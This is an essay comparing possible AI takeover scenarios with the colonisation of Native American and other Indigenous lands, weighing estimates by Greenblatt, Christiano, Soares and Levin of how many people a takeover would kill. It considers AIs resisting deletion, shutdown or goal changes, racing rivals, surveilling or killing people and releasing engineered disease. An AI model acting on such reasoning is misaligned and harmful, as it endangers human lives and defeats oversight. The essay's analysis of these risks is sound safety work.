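Humans and AIs could not simply sign a peace treaty, because no court would survive to punish whoever broke it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. Suppose each deal is worth 3 units to each side, attacking would gain either side 5,000, and the two sides can go on making deals indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than it could have gained by attacking.

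That sum leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more deals, but that is true only up to a point. If an AI values each deal 0.1% less than the one before, all its future deals together are worth only 3,000 to it, so it attacks. An AI that makes one deal a day would have to be impatient to value deals this way, discounting the future by about 31% a year, but one that makes a single deal a year would attack even though it is extremely patient, discounting the future by only 0.1% a year.

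The proposal also depends on each deal remaining worthwhile for the AI. Salib and Goldstein concede that trade in resources alone keeps the peace only until the resources have been traded. After that, AIs would need a reason to want human work. They cite evidence that trade reduces violence, such as an experiment in which Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But everyone in these studies had something the other side could keep buying.

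Granting AIs rights is most convincing as a way to keep moderately capable AIs from attempting a takeover. Once AIs have taken over, they no longer need people to grant them rights.

AIs could also keep strict property rules among themselves that excluded humans. The European empires did this in North America. Under the doctrine of discovery, which the Supreme Court adopted in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the empire that reached a territory first had the sole right to acquire land there from its inhabitants. The Court explained that the European nations needed such a rule to avoid war with each other. The empires largely followed the rule, and it made Native land cheaper to take.

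Even if property rights covered humans, the rules might be changed or abused to harm them. Oil made the Osage of Oklahoma some of the richest people in the world in the 1920s, because they had kept the rights to the minerals under their reservation. Congress then required many of them to have guardians, usually local white men, who controlled their spending and often stole from them. Other people murdered dozens of Osage for their shares of the oil money. The Osage Nation still owns the minerals, so its property rights did provide some protection.

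Salib and Goldstein give an older example in a footnote. The Portuguese Inquisition went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent because it could confiscate everything they had. Wealth that its owners can't defend tempts others to take it, so the rise in land values that is supposed to protect humans would make robbing them more worthwhile.

Voting would do little to protect humans if AIs could vote too. An AI can copy itself in minutes, so AI voters could soon outnumber people and then set the taxes on land. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, partly because it would upset the balance that their proposal depends on. They take no firm position on whether AIs should have political rights.

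### Losing the land by selling it

AIs might be able to deprive people of the land they live off without breaking any law. Suppose a hundred people live off twenty hectares, and ten of them own two hectares each. A company run by AIs offers to rent all of it for 10,000 a hectare per year. Each owner would receive 20,000 a year, far more than she could earn by farming, so they all accept. The other ninety people earn 50 each, or 4,500 in total, and now need 180,000 to rent enough land elsewhere at the same price. Whether they eat depends on the owners' willingness to cover the difference, which would take nearly all the rent they receive.

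Owners who sell their land outright have to invest the money well enough to keep up with rising rents, or they will eventually be in the same position as the ninety.

In the early nineteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of families because sheep farmers offered higher rents than the families could pay. The law allowed the evictions. Some of the families sailed to the Red River, in what is now Manitoba, where Lord Selkirk was starting a farming colony in fur-trade country.

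*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers a near future in which AIs carry out long, complex plans across the economy with little human oversight. Such an AI could control land without having the right to own it if it managed a company that had that right.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) includes this kind of loss in a wider argument. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government, without any hostile AI or sudden leap in technology, until the loss became catastrophic and permanent. Governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens could afford land. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one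 such path, in which widespread AI takes over people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a real weakness, because a slow loss gives people more chances to stop it than a sudden attack does. People who could no longer afford food would vote, strike and riot rather than wait through several more years of AI progress, and a government that still answered to them could tax land or ban its sale to AI companies.

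They would have to act early, though. In the worked example, wages stop covering food when rents have risen two and a half times, and at that stage landowners are only getting richer. Many voters own homes or have pensions invested in the companies doing the buying. By the time most people wanted to stop the sales, AIs might already own much of the land and run much of the government. The gradual path is less certain to end in disaster than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but people might not notice in time.

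Korinek lists three policies that might help: paying everyone enough to live on, steering technology in a better direction, and creating a "human reservation", in which people hold restricted property rights. An obvious restriction would be a ban on selling the land to an AI. People would then keep enough land to feed themselves even if a solar company offered a hundred times what a farmer could pay.

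For most of the nineteenth century, the United States tried to protect land on reservations by barring the people who lived there from selling it to settlers. The individual plots created by the Dawes Act of 1887 eventually lost this protection, and some owners then sold their land at low prices or lost it over unpaid taxes. Most people on the reservations were not American citizens when the act passed and could not vote for the Congress that made the change.

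## Would one AI behave differently from many competing AIs?

Much of the pressure on Native land came from private settlers whose own governments had told them to stay away. These settlers had no army and usually no legal title to the land they farmed, but the authorities either could not remove them or chose not to.

### A line in the mountains

In October 1763 Britain forbade its American colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains. It had just won France's claims to the region and did not want to pay for another war there. Settlers were already moving in, and that summer Native nations from the Ohio Valley and the Great Lakes had attacked British forts in Pontiac's Rebellion. According to Mount Vernon's *Proclamation Line of 1763*, officials also wanted to keep colonists close enough to control politically and economically.

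Settlers crossed the line with few consequences. Britain assigned two superintendents for Indian affairs to remove them, but the superintendents failed, according to Our American Revolution's *The Proclamation Line*. The government that drew the line was 3,000 miles away. The ban did hold back land companies, which needed legal title to sell plots, but a family that only wanted to farm could start without it.

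In a letter to William Crawford dated 17 September 1767, George Washington called the ban a "temporary expedient to quiet the Minds of the Indians". He expected it to lapse within a few years, and thought that anyone who failed to mark out good land in the meantime would lose the chance for good. He asked Crawford, who had land in western Pennsylvania, to search for some while pretending to hunt game. He warned that if word got out, other people would make the same plan, and the rival claims might ruin the plan for everyone. Washington had little to gain by obeying the ban if someone else was going to take the land.

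### Pardons for squatters

In 1807, President Jefferson signed a law that let the army remove squatters, people who had settled on land without title. He had recommended this remedy to Judge Campbell fifteen years earlier. But officials rarely used the law, and the *History of Public Land Law Development* concludes that it "had accomplished little". Congress passed 24 special acts before 1820, and another 15 by 1837, to forgive squatters who had broken the law.

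Many squatters could not afford to settle legally. In 1820 the smallest plot the government would sell cost $100 in cash, about a hundred days' pay for a farm worker in Massachusetts. Surveyors could also take years to prepare land for auction. The pardons gave squatters preemption, the right to buy their plots at the minimum price before anyone else could bid. Each pardon gave later squatters more reason to expect another. In 1841 Congress made preemption permanent for plots of up to 160 acres, and the Homestead Act of 1862 gave 160 acres to settlers who paid a $10 fee and lived there for five years.

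Allen and Leonard (2021), in *Late Homesteading*, argue that the US government used homesteaders to hold land that other people claimed, rather than simply losing control. They count about 3.1 million homesteads in sixteen western states and date 78% of them to the 1890s or later, when Native nations no longer posed a military threat. In their view, the government feared losing in court over land it had taken on dubious terms. Once settlers had built farms there, a court could order the government to pay compensation but could hardly return the land. They find that late homesteads were concentrated on the land most open to such challenges. This fits their theory, although officials may also have opened that land because it was what they had left to give away.

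So settlers sometimes forced the government's hand and sometimes did its work. Either way, their arrival put nearby land at risk. The evidence that even sparse settlement in the next county was enough comes from a hazard model, the kind of model that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here it estimates the chance that a nation cedes land in a county for the first time in a given decade, if it has not already done so:

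chance = baseline chance × e^(xβ)

In this formula, x stands for the density of settlers in the county at the start of the decade, the highest density in any neighbouring county, and the county's size. β is the set of weights on these variables that best fits the records of past cessions. The model can therefore compare counties that had equally few settlers of their own but whose neighbours were settled at different densities.

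Some of the effect may be coincidence, because settlers liked to live beside land they expected the government to open soon. But it fits officials' complaints at the time that people who settled at the edge of Native land did not stay there.

### The treaties the Senate hid

In 1851 and 1852, federal commissioners signed eighteen treaties with more than a hundred Native nations in California. The nations gave up about 66.5 million acres and were to keep about 8.5 million, roughly a twelfth of the state. The gold rush was three years old, and some of the reserved land contained gold. California's senators objected, and the Senate refused to ratify the treaties. It also ordered them kept secret, and they stayed in its archives until 1905, according to the Muwekma Ohlone Tribe's *Government Treaties with Native Americans*.

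Senator John Weller said that six of the reservations were in a single county, one of the best for mining. He predicted that miners would go there as soon as digging paid better than it did elsewhere, and that "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders".

Weller had an obvious motive for saying this, since he represented the state that wanted the gold. A government that tried harder might have kept some miners out. But his reasoning about the miners was sound. A miner who stayed away from a rich reservation out of conscience would have left the gold for the next man, and the nation living there would still have lost its land.

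### Two AIs and one month

An AI with no rivals could pause for a month to protect people and lose only about 2 parts in 100 billion of what it could eventually reach, but an AI with a rival would be more like the miner.

Suppose two AIs are the same size and each doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to move people to safety, its rival will be twice as large when it starts again, and will stay twice as large if both keep doubling at the same pace. The AI that paused ends up with a third of the total instead of half.

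If both AIs pause, each still ends up with half, and together they lose only the 2 parts in 100 billion. Both could prefer this outcome and still not pause, because either could get two-thirds by continuing while the other waits. Pausing alone might not save anyone, since the rival's factories would keep heating the planet.

Monthly doubling is much faster than the yearly doubling that Binder's work suggests for existing technology. At the slower pace, a month matters less:

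| What one of two equal rivals does alone | Its share of the total afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Pauses for a month, when both double monthly | 33% |
| Pauses for a month, when both double yearly | 48.6% |
| Gives up 3% of its capacity once to look after people | 49.2% |
| Keeps a liveable Earth by starting in space with a hundredth of the equipment | 1% |

The fourth row matters because an AI might not have to stop everything to save people. Once its economy was large enough, it could feed everyone indoors with about 3% of its energy, which is a small loss however fast its rivals are growing. But moving everyone into shelters might take weeks however many resources the AI used, and rivals that doubled monthly could not wait that long.

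Even an AI that ends up with 48.6% gives up nearly 3% of what it would have had, which is more than a billion times the share that a lone AI loses through the same delay. A very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough for a lone AI to accept its loss, but this AI would need a much stronger one. An AI would have to give up almost everything to keep Earth liveable if its rival did not do the same.

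### How long would the race last?

Paul Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that AIs at war might have to grow fast or grab resources from humans to win. AIs as a whole would gain almost nothing by growing a few days sooner, but a single AI that did so before its rivals could gain a much larger share.

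In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says such a race is dangerous only if the AIs can't coordinate and protecting people would take a substantial fraction of the resources of any AI that tried it. Judging by the table, the second condition depends heavily on what "protecting" means. An AI could feed people in shelters without falling far behind a rival, but it would fall far behind if it left the Earth as it is.

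Soares replied to Christiano that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected they disagreed about how hard it would be for one AI to gain a decisive advantage. If that is easy, the fight will be short, and the winner can then be patient.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, offer a simple model of who is right. The first AI to become powerful starts preparing an attack on any others. A second AI arrives after some lag and starts preparing a defence. The first AI wins outright if

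attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the second AI arrives 60 days after the first, it is far too late to defend itself. If an attack takes 30 days and the second AI arrives after 15, its defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that attacks will be quicker to prepare than defences and that the lag will be more than long enough for the first AI to win. Part of their evidence is that attackers have the advantage in computer security when neither side has invested much. But defenders may have the advantage when both sides have invested heavily, as two superintelligences presumably would.

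If Soares is right that the war would be short, industrial expansion would have little time to hurt anyone during it. Waste heat becomes deadly after nine or ten doublings, which would take nine or ten years at yearly doubling but less than a year at monthly doubling. A short war could still kill many people in other ways, especially if the AIs fought over power stations and factories in populated areas.

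An AI that had defeated its rivals would no longer face pressure from them, but it would not necessarily be kind. The United States had no serious competitor for Cherokee land in the 1830s, yet it still forced the Cherokee out. An AI that cared nothing for people would expand at their expense with or without a rival, so a quick victory by one AI helps people only if that AI has at least a slight reason to spare them.

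### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson imagines colonists in an endless race from star to star. Their goals vary, nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, and whoever arrives first keeps what is there. Eventually, the colonists at the frontier would be the ones who move fastest, whatever most colonists wanted at the start.

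In his model, colonists settle at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" that start new colonies. The expected number of seeds that survive to start one is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources the colony has built up, C is the cost of one seed and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the trip. A family of colonies can last only if G is at least 1. The fastest families keep it at exactly 1, because a colony that could expect more than one survivor could have launched earlier.

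Suppose a colony starts with one unit of resources and doubles them every year, a seed costs one unit, and one seed in a thousand survives. After ten years the colony has 1,024 units, enough to launch seeds for about one survivor. If it waits an eleventh year, it can launch enough for about two. A line of colonies that always waits the extra year will number about a thousand after ten generations, but it will be ten years behind the frontier, and more and more of the good stars will already be taken when it arrives.

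Colonists at the frontier therefore use up each star system as fast as they can and don't care about its condition once their seeds have left. Hanson also finds that, in the cases he could solve, they should not launch until growth at home slows. If the first colonists to leave our solar system already had the preferences that the race rewards, they would exploit it thoroughly before leaving, which would be bad for anyone living on Earth.

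But the first colonists would not have been through any such selection, which takes many generations of colonies. *Space races* points out that Hanson assumes short trips between stars. If probes can instead fly straight to distant galaxies, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, there are few generations and much less time for the fastest to crowd out the rest. Hanson himself claimed only that the assumptions behind a later version had at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants.

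*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) also describes how a strong and stable central government could stop the race. It could keep colonisation slow if it made sure that every colonist wanted it slow. It would have to act early, while the economy at home is still growing quickly, because richer and more advanced pursuers can later overtake anyone who breaks away then. Once growth at home slows and the fastest colonists are light years away, nobody can catch or threaten them.

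Britain had a milder form of this problem in 1763, when an ocean separated its government from the frontier. Rival AIs that had just taken over would not have it yet, because all their factories would be on one planet, where they could easily watch each other. They would still be there during the years that decided whether people on Earth survived. So an agreement would be hardest to keep on the frontier that Hanson describes and probably easiest to keep on Earth.

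### Could AIs agree to wait?

Settlers could not have made such an agreement even if they had wanted to, because nobody could make promises on behalf of them all. The settler population of the United States grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and new people kept arriving.

There may be only a few distinct AIs to bring together. Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. This assumes that copies of an AI keep the same goals, which is likely at first but less certain if they learn separately for years.

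AIs might also be able to make promises that people can't. One could let a rival inspect a copy of its code before they made a deal. Two AIs could build a third that pursued both their goals in agreed proportions, then give it their factories. Neither could then grow stronger than the other and break the deal, as the United States did with many of its treaties with Native nations.

All of this is speculative. The rival has to know that the copy is genuine and be able to tell from it what the AI will do, and nobody today can read a large neural network well enough for that. An AI growing faster than its rival may prefer to wait until it can dictate terms. The most dangerous period would be the beginning, when AIs might be strong enough to fight over the world but not yet good enough at checking each other's promises.

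An agreement between AIs could leave people out, just as the European empires left out North America's inhabitants when they agreed on rules for dividing it. But if AIs could make binding deals, a single AI that cared about people could protect them by giving up very little. An indifferent and patient rival would lose so little by waiting a month that it should accept a tiny amount of resources in return. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of caring enough to offer such a deal, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did.

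Without binding deals the odds reverse, because one AI that refuses to wait pressures all the others to hurry. I think whether AIs can make binding deals matters more than how many there are. Ten that could trust each other might be safer for people than one, and two that could not might be worse. The kind AI would still be vulnerable to blackmail, since a rival that knew how much it cared about people could threaten them to get better terms.

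### Humans as allies

Competing AIs that cannot agree may look for help, including from people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many superintelligences partly for this reason. They suppose that each AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single AI would then have a 90% chance of not sharing them, whereas a large population of AIs would include some that took humanity's side. Even if most did not, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do.

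Native nations had this kind of influence while several empires wanted North America, because an empire at war needed their warriors. In its first years the United States feared an invasion from Canada. It treated the nations as possible allies who might otherwise join its enemies, which strengthened their position in bargaining over land. Competition between squatters never helped them in this way, because squatters needed only their fields.

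People could offer AIs something similar for a time, since they control most of the world's weapons and AIs would still need human labour. Greenblatt notes in the Redwood Research piece that an AI might spare people to keep human allies during a transition.

Being an ally is also dangerous. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that people could become civilian casualties in a long conflict between AIs, and they prefer many AIs to one only if such conflicts are rare. Alliances can end without the weaker ally having a say. When France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763, the Native nations that had fought beside it were not at the negotiations, and Britain was the only empire left for them to deal with in the Ohio Valley.

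## Would an AI remove people for reasons other than resources?

Most of the Indigenous people who died in the first century of European colonisation in the Americas lived where the colonisers wanted workers more than farmland. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 regional estimates and concluded that about 60 million people lived in the Americas before 1492. By 1600 only about 6 million remained. England did not yet have a lasting colony in the Americas, and Spain ruled Mexico and the Andes largely for silver, tribute and labour. The Spanish lost a worker or a taxpayer with each death, yet Mexico and the Andes each lost roughly nine-tenths of their people.

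These totals are rough, especially the later one, because few good counts survive from around 1600. But even if they are far off, the desire for farmland cannot explain tens of millions of the deaths.

### How much of it was disease?

Koch and colleagues think epidemics caused most of the deaths. A disease new to a population typically killed about 30% of it, and at least eight major ones reached the Americas. If each killed 30% of those who had survived the earlier ones, about 6% of the population (0.7^8) would be left.

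That calculation leaves out births. A population that loses 30% of its people and then grows by 1% a year returns to its old size in 36 years. Europe lost between 30% and 50% of its people to the Black Death and eventually recovered. Many Native populations had little chance to recover, partly because more epidemics followed and colonists enslaved them, fought them and moved them off their land. Hunger and upheaval also lowered birth rates.

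Collen, Johar and colleagues (2022), in *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, describe two rival explanations for the deaths of Indigenous Americans after European contact. The "Virgin Soil" hypothesis is that Indigenous people had an inborn susceptibility to unfamiliar germs. The "Black Legend" hypothesis puts more weight on war, killings, famine and forced movement. The researchers consider the debate unresolved, and note that smallpox still killed about 30% of the Europeans it infected after many centuries in Europe.

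In *Virgin Soils Revisited*, Jones (2003) objects that historians who write that Native people had "no immunity" conflate several claims. Native people might have lacked protective genes, or the antibodies that Europeans acquired by catching the diseases as children, or hunger and exhaustion might have weakened them. Jones thinks that the share of deaths due to genes or lack of earlier exposure is "probably unknowable", but that living conditions clearly affected how each population fared. According to a review of *Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs*, the historian Paul Kelton also disputes the usual claim that smallpox caused most Native deaths.

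Better records might not settle each cause's share of the deaths, because the causes made each other worse. Suppose an epidemic alone would kill 30% of a nation and eviction alone would kill 10%, but the two together would kill 60% because the epidemic would strike people who had just lost their homes and crops. We could correctly attribute 30 of those 60 points to disease if we count it first, or 50 if we count eviction first.

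The Jemez villages of New Mexico show how much the conditions of contact could affect a population. Spaniards first reached the region in 1539, but Harvard Gazette's *New World devastation* (2016) reports that the villages did not collapse until after 1620, once Franciscan priests, who came mainly for converts, had built missions there. The population fell from about 6,500 to fewer than 900 within sixty years. Researchers estimated the population from the size of 18 ruined villages and dated the collapse from the trees that grew over them. SMU, one researcher's university, says daily contact at the missions brought disease, violence and famine together.

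Modelling described in ConservationBytes' *Sydney’s 1789 smallpox epidemic came from the First Fleet* (2026) suggests that smallpox spread from the British outpost at Sydney and killed up to 220,000 Aboriginal people, perhaps over several decades. A separate study puts Australia's Indigenous population in 1788 at up to 3 million, compared with about 300,000 in earlier studies, according to Live Science's *British vial of smallpox scabs triggered the devastating 1789 outbreak*. Smithsonian Magazine quotes that study's median estimate of 2.4 million additional deaths from disease, social disruption and frontier violence. If both studies are right, the first epidemic caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Later diseases could have caused many of the rest, so these estimates don't show that settlers killed those people.

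In 1781 and 1782, smallpox also killed many of the people who hunted for the Hudson's Bay Company. The traders wanted furs, not farmland, and nursed some of the sick. Movich is therefore right that much of the worst harm was unintended, though land-taking often made it deadlier. An AI could cause similar harm by accident. If a struggle for control cut off electricity, clean water and food deliveries for months, many people would die even if the AI wanted nothing they had.

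### Locke and waste land

Settlers who wanted land also wanted to believe they had a right to it. The English philosopher John Locke, who had been secretary to the proprietors of the Carolina colony, gave them the best-known argument in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He wrote that people own their labour and make land their own by working it. By this reasoning, an Indian who killed a deer owned the deer but not the forest he hunted in. He called land that nobody ploughed, planted or grazed "waste".

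Locke compared an acre of English wheat with an equally fertile acre in America. He valued the English acre's yearly benefit to mankind at five pounds and the benefit an Indian got from the American acre at less than a thousandth of that. In his view, someone who enclosed and farmed the American acre therefore added to what mankind had in common. But he also said that a person should leave enough land, and as good, for others, and should not take more than he could use before it spoiled.

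Even by its own standard, the argument fails for the many Native nations that farmed. It also depends on a peculiar measure of value. Locke asked what an Indian's gains from the land would sell for in England, and left out what the land was worth to the people whose home it was.

Governments used this reasoning selectively. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether farmers had an abstract right to expel hunters, and the United States went on buying land. Britain was less cautious in Australia. When the settler John Batman claimed in 1835 to have bought land around present-day Melbourne from its Aboriginal owners, the governor declared the deal void, saying the land belonged to the Crown.

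### Did the ideas matter, or only the land?

Wolfe thought such ideas mostly served the desire for territory. His best evidence is that white Americans applied opposite racial rules to Black and Native people. Anyone with a Black ancestor counted as Black, which under slavery gave slaveholders more people to own. Native people who had children with outsiders could stop counting as Native, which left fewer people with a claim to land. General contempt for other races would not explain why one rule enlarged a group and the other shrank it.

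Other scholars think ideas played a larger role, independent of the desire for land. The legal historian Robert Williams traced the European claim to rule non-Christian lands back to medieval church law, long before Europeans wanted land in Virginia. Priests would also have had little reason to go to Jemez if religion had been only an excuse for taking land.

Wolfe's theory has more trouble explaining what happened to the Herero of what is now Namibia. After they rose against German rule in 1904, General Lothar von Trotha drove them into the desert and ordered his troops to shoot those who stayed in the colony. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had opposed their destruction, partly because the colony needed them as labourers and herders. Most of the Herero died. Settlers had wanted their land and cattle, but that motive alone would have favoured keeping more of them alive to work. Wolfe's theory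 explains why settlers pushed people off their land better than it explains how many they killed.

### Would an AI need an excuse?

Settlers had to justify themselves to courts, voters, investors, rival empires and often their own consciences. An AI that had taken over would not have to persuade anyone. It might need to justify itself earlier on, while it still relied on human helpers, but it could use the arguments for conquest in its training data without having to believe them.

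An AI without racial hatred would lack one of the motives that made colonisation so deadly. It would also lack a restraint, the need to feel in the right. People who have that need can sometimes be shamed by their own principles, as Locke's conditions for claiming land might have shamed a settler who took far more than he could farm.

Yudkowsky's line about atoms that an AI "can use for something else" resembles Locke's argument that uncultivated land is waste. In both, a thing's value depends on what a newcomer could make of it, regardless of its worth to whoever has it now. Solar panels collect far more energy from a field than wheat does, so an AI could call an English wheat field waste on roughly the same grounds that Locke applied to an American forest.

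But Locke was claiming a right, while Yudkowsky was predicting what an indifferent AI would do. His prediction does not require the AI to think people are wasting their atoms or to have any opinion about who deserves them.

### A second superintelligence

An AI that wanted nothing on Earth might still act to prevent people from stopping it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a match for the first even if people alone were not. He thinks killing everyone would be much easier than watching everyone, since people would keep trying to evade the surveillance.

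Carl Shulman replies that an advanced AI would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to each person. The guards would be copies of the secure machines that the AIs already used everywhere else, so nobody would have to invent a special system for watching humans.

The resources an AI would need to guard every person depend on when it has to do so. A single advanced AI chip today uses about 1,000 watts. One for each of eight billion people would use 8 trillion watts, or 40% of all the energy humanity uses, and nobody could make that many chips for years. After seven doublings of the energy supply, the same guards would need about 0.3% of it. More efficient chips would lower that share further.

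The AI might not have to watch everyone, though. Building a superintelligence by anything like today's methods would take huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. An AI could seize the factories and data centres and leave most people unsupervised. This would work less well if someone discovered how to build a dangerous AI on ordinary computers.

A patient AI has a stronger reason to worry about rivals than about delay. Waiting a month for people's sake would lose it about 2 parts in 100 billion of the resources it could reach. If leaving people alive carried a one-in-a-billion chance that they would build a rival that took everything, the average loss would be fifty times as large. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could push the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.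 Nobody can estimate probabilities that small with any confidence, but his claim is plausible once the AI has spread to other stars, because a rival built on Earth could no longer take everything.

AI Impacts considers the possibility that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone, for instance because it still needed people to keep its machines running. An AI without long-term goals might not care about that risk, but it would also have less reason than an AI with such goals to seize control and remove people. The AI's need for human labor would protect people only until robots could do the work.

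### Would people fight back?

The researcher John Clark Levin thinks the result would probably be either few deaths or extinction. He finds it hard to imagine people dying passively as factories spread. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight desperately, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die while the rest survived, the AI would have to care about people just enough not to kill them on purpose, but too little to stop its industry from killing them.

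He adds that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic unless patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. He compares this loosely to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people. In the other 63% of cases, it kills fewer than 1%. He says these estimates imply that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That figure follows if about half of people die in the 8% of cases and none of the 63% involves a takeover. But an AI might take control without killing many people. If such takeovers made up 10 of those 63 percentage points, the average would fall to about 70%.

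Under colonialism, Indigenous peoples mostly fought back, suffered terrible losses and survived, a middle outcome that Levin thinks unlikely with an AI. They survived because conquerors usually stopped killing once resistance no longer threatened them, and an AI could stop for the same reason. Levin's best answer is that modern weapons make partial destruction less likely, and that an AI far stronger than humanity would have more than enough power to kill everyone. But that power wouldn't give it a reason to continue after people had surrendered.

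He also doubts that a dangerous AI would calculate so carefully. He thinks current AIs often defy people when they have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI like that might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, so we could not rule this out by estimating what it would gain.

### Why weaker AIs might kill more

Greenblatt estimates that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill 25% of people on average. In his notes for Redwood Research, he says it could actually kill most people or almost nobody.

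He expects more deaths if the AIs are less powerful, because they would be less sure of winning without killing people. Suppose an AI dislikes mass killing enough to give up to one percentage point of its chance of success to avoid it. A strong AI might have a 99.98% chance of winning without killing many people and a 99.99% chance if it killed billions, so it would spare them. A weaker AI that could raise its chance from 60% to 80% by releasing an engineered disease would release it.

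Christiano similarly argues that a weak AI might threaten cities to make governments back down and then carry out its threats, or might be unable to make sure people were harmless without killing them. Even an AI that had taken over most of the world could decide to kill people to keep control. Failed takeover attempts could also be deadly, and if there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that at least one would benefit from a pandemic.

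The reverse was true of land, which weaker settlers were more likely to buy. Settlers too weak to fight a war could stay home, and those who lost a battle could usually return to their own country, but an AI that expected its developers to delete it might have no safe place to retreat to.

Small forces have sometimes killed many people because they felt vulnerable. In 1519 Hernán Cortés, marching through Mexico with several hundred Spaniards and thousands of Indigenous allies, said he had discovered a planned ambush in the city of Cholula. His forces killed thousands of its inhabitants. Historians disagree about whether there was a plot. During Pontiac's Rebellion in 1763, British officers besieged at Fort Pitt gave two Delaware envoys blankets and a handkerchief from the fort's smallpox hospital. The officers wanted to weaken an enemy they could not drive off. Smallpox was already in the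 region, so it is unclear whether the gift infected anyone.

A weak AI can also have a reason to spare people, since mass killing would make it hard to keep any human allies it still needed. Its weakness is most dangerous when it has a deadly weapon and depends on few human helpers.

### AIs that want to hurt people

An AI might also kill people because of what it wants for them. Training constantly involves people, so an AI could end up with strange preferences about humans. Greenblatt puts the chance of mass death from such motives at 8%, including some changes to living people that he counts as deaths, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI.

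He keeps the figure low because he expects an AI that thought over its values to end up caring about something less specific than the condition of people alive today. That is a reasonable guess about a reflective AI, but it gives little reason to expect the same of the deluded kind that worries Levin. Greenblatt also mentions AIs that might harm people to threaten someone else who cares about them. This could be worse than death for the victims, because a hostage is useful only while the AI can still threaten further harm.

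### If AIs wanted no resources

Suppose misaligned AIs took over but had no use for land, energy or matter beyond what they already ran on. Deaths from industrial expansion would disappear. On Greenblatt's figures, the chance of extinction would fall from about 25% to about 9%, with 5% from the takeover and 4% from active hostility. Most of the expected deaths would remain, because about 30% of people would still die on average, instead of 50%.

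This sum is rough because he made his estimates for AIs in general. AIs that wanted no resources would have less reason to take over. Some might still take over to stop people from switching them off or changing their goals. They would have the most reason to kill people at the beginning, while people could still do either.
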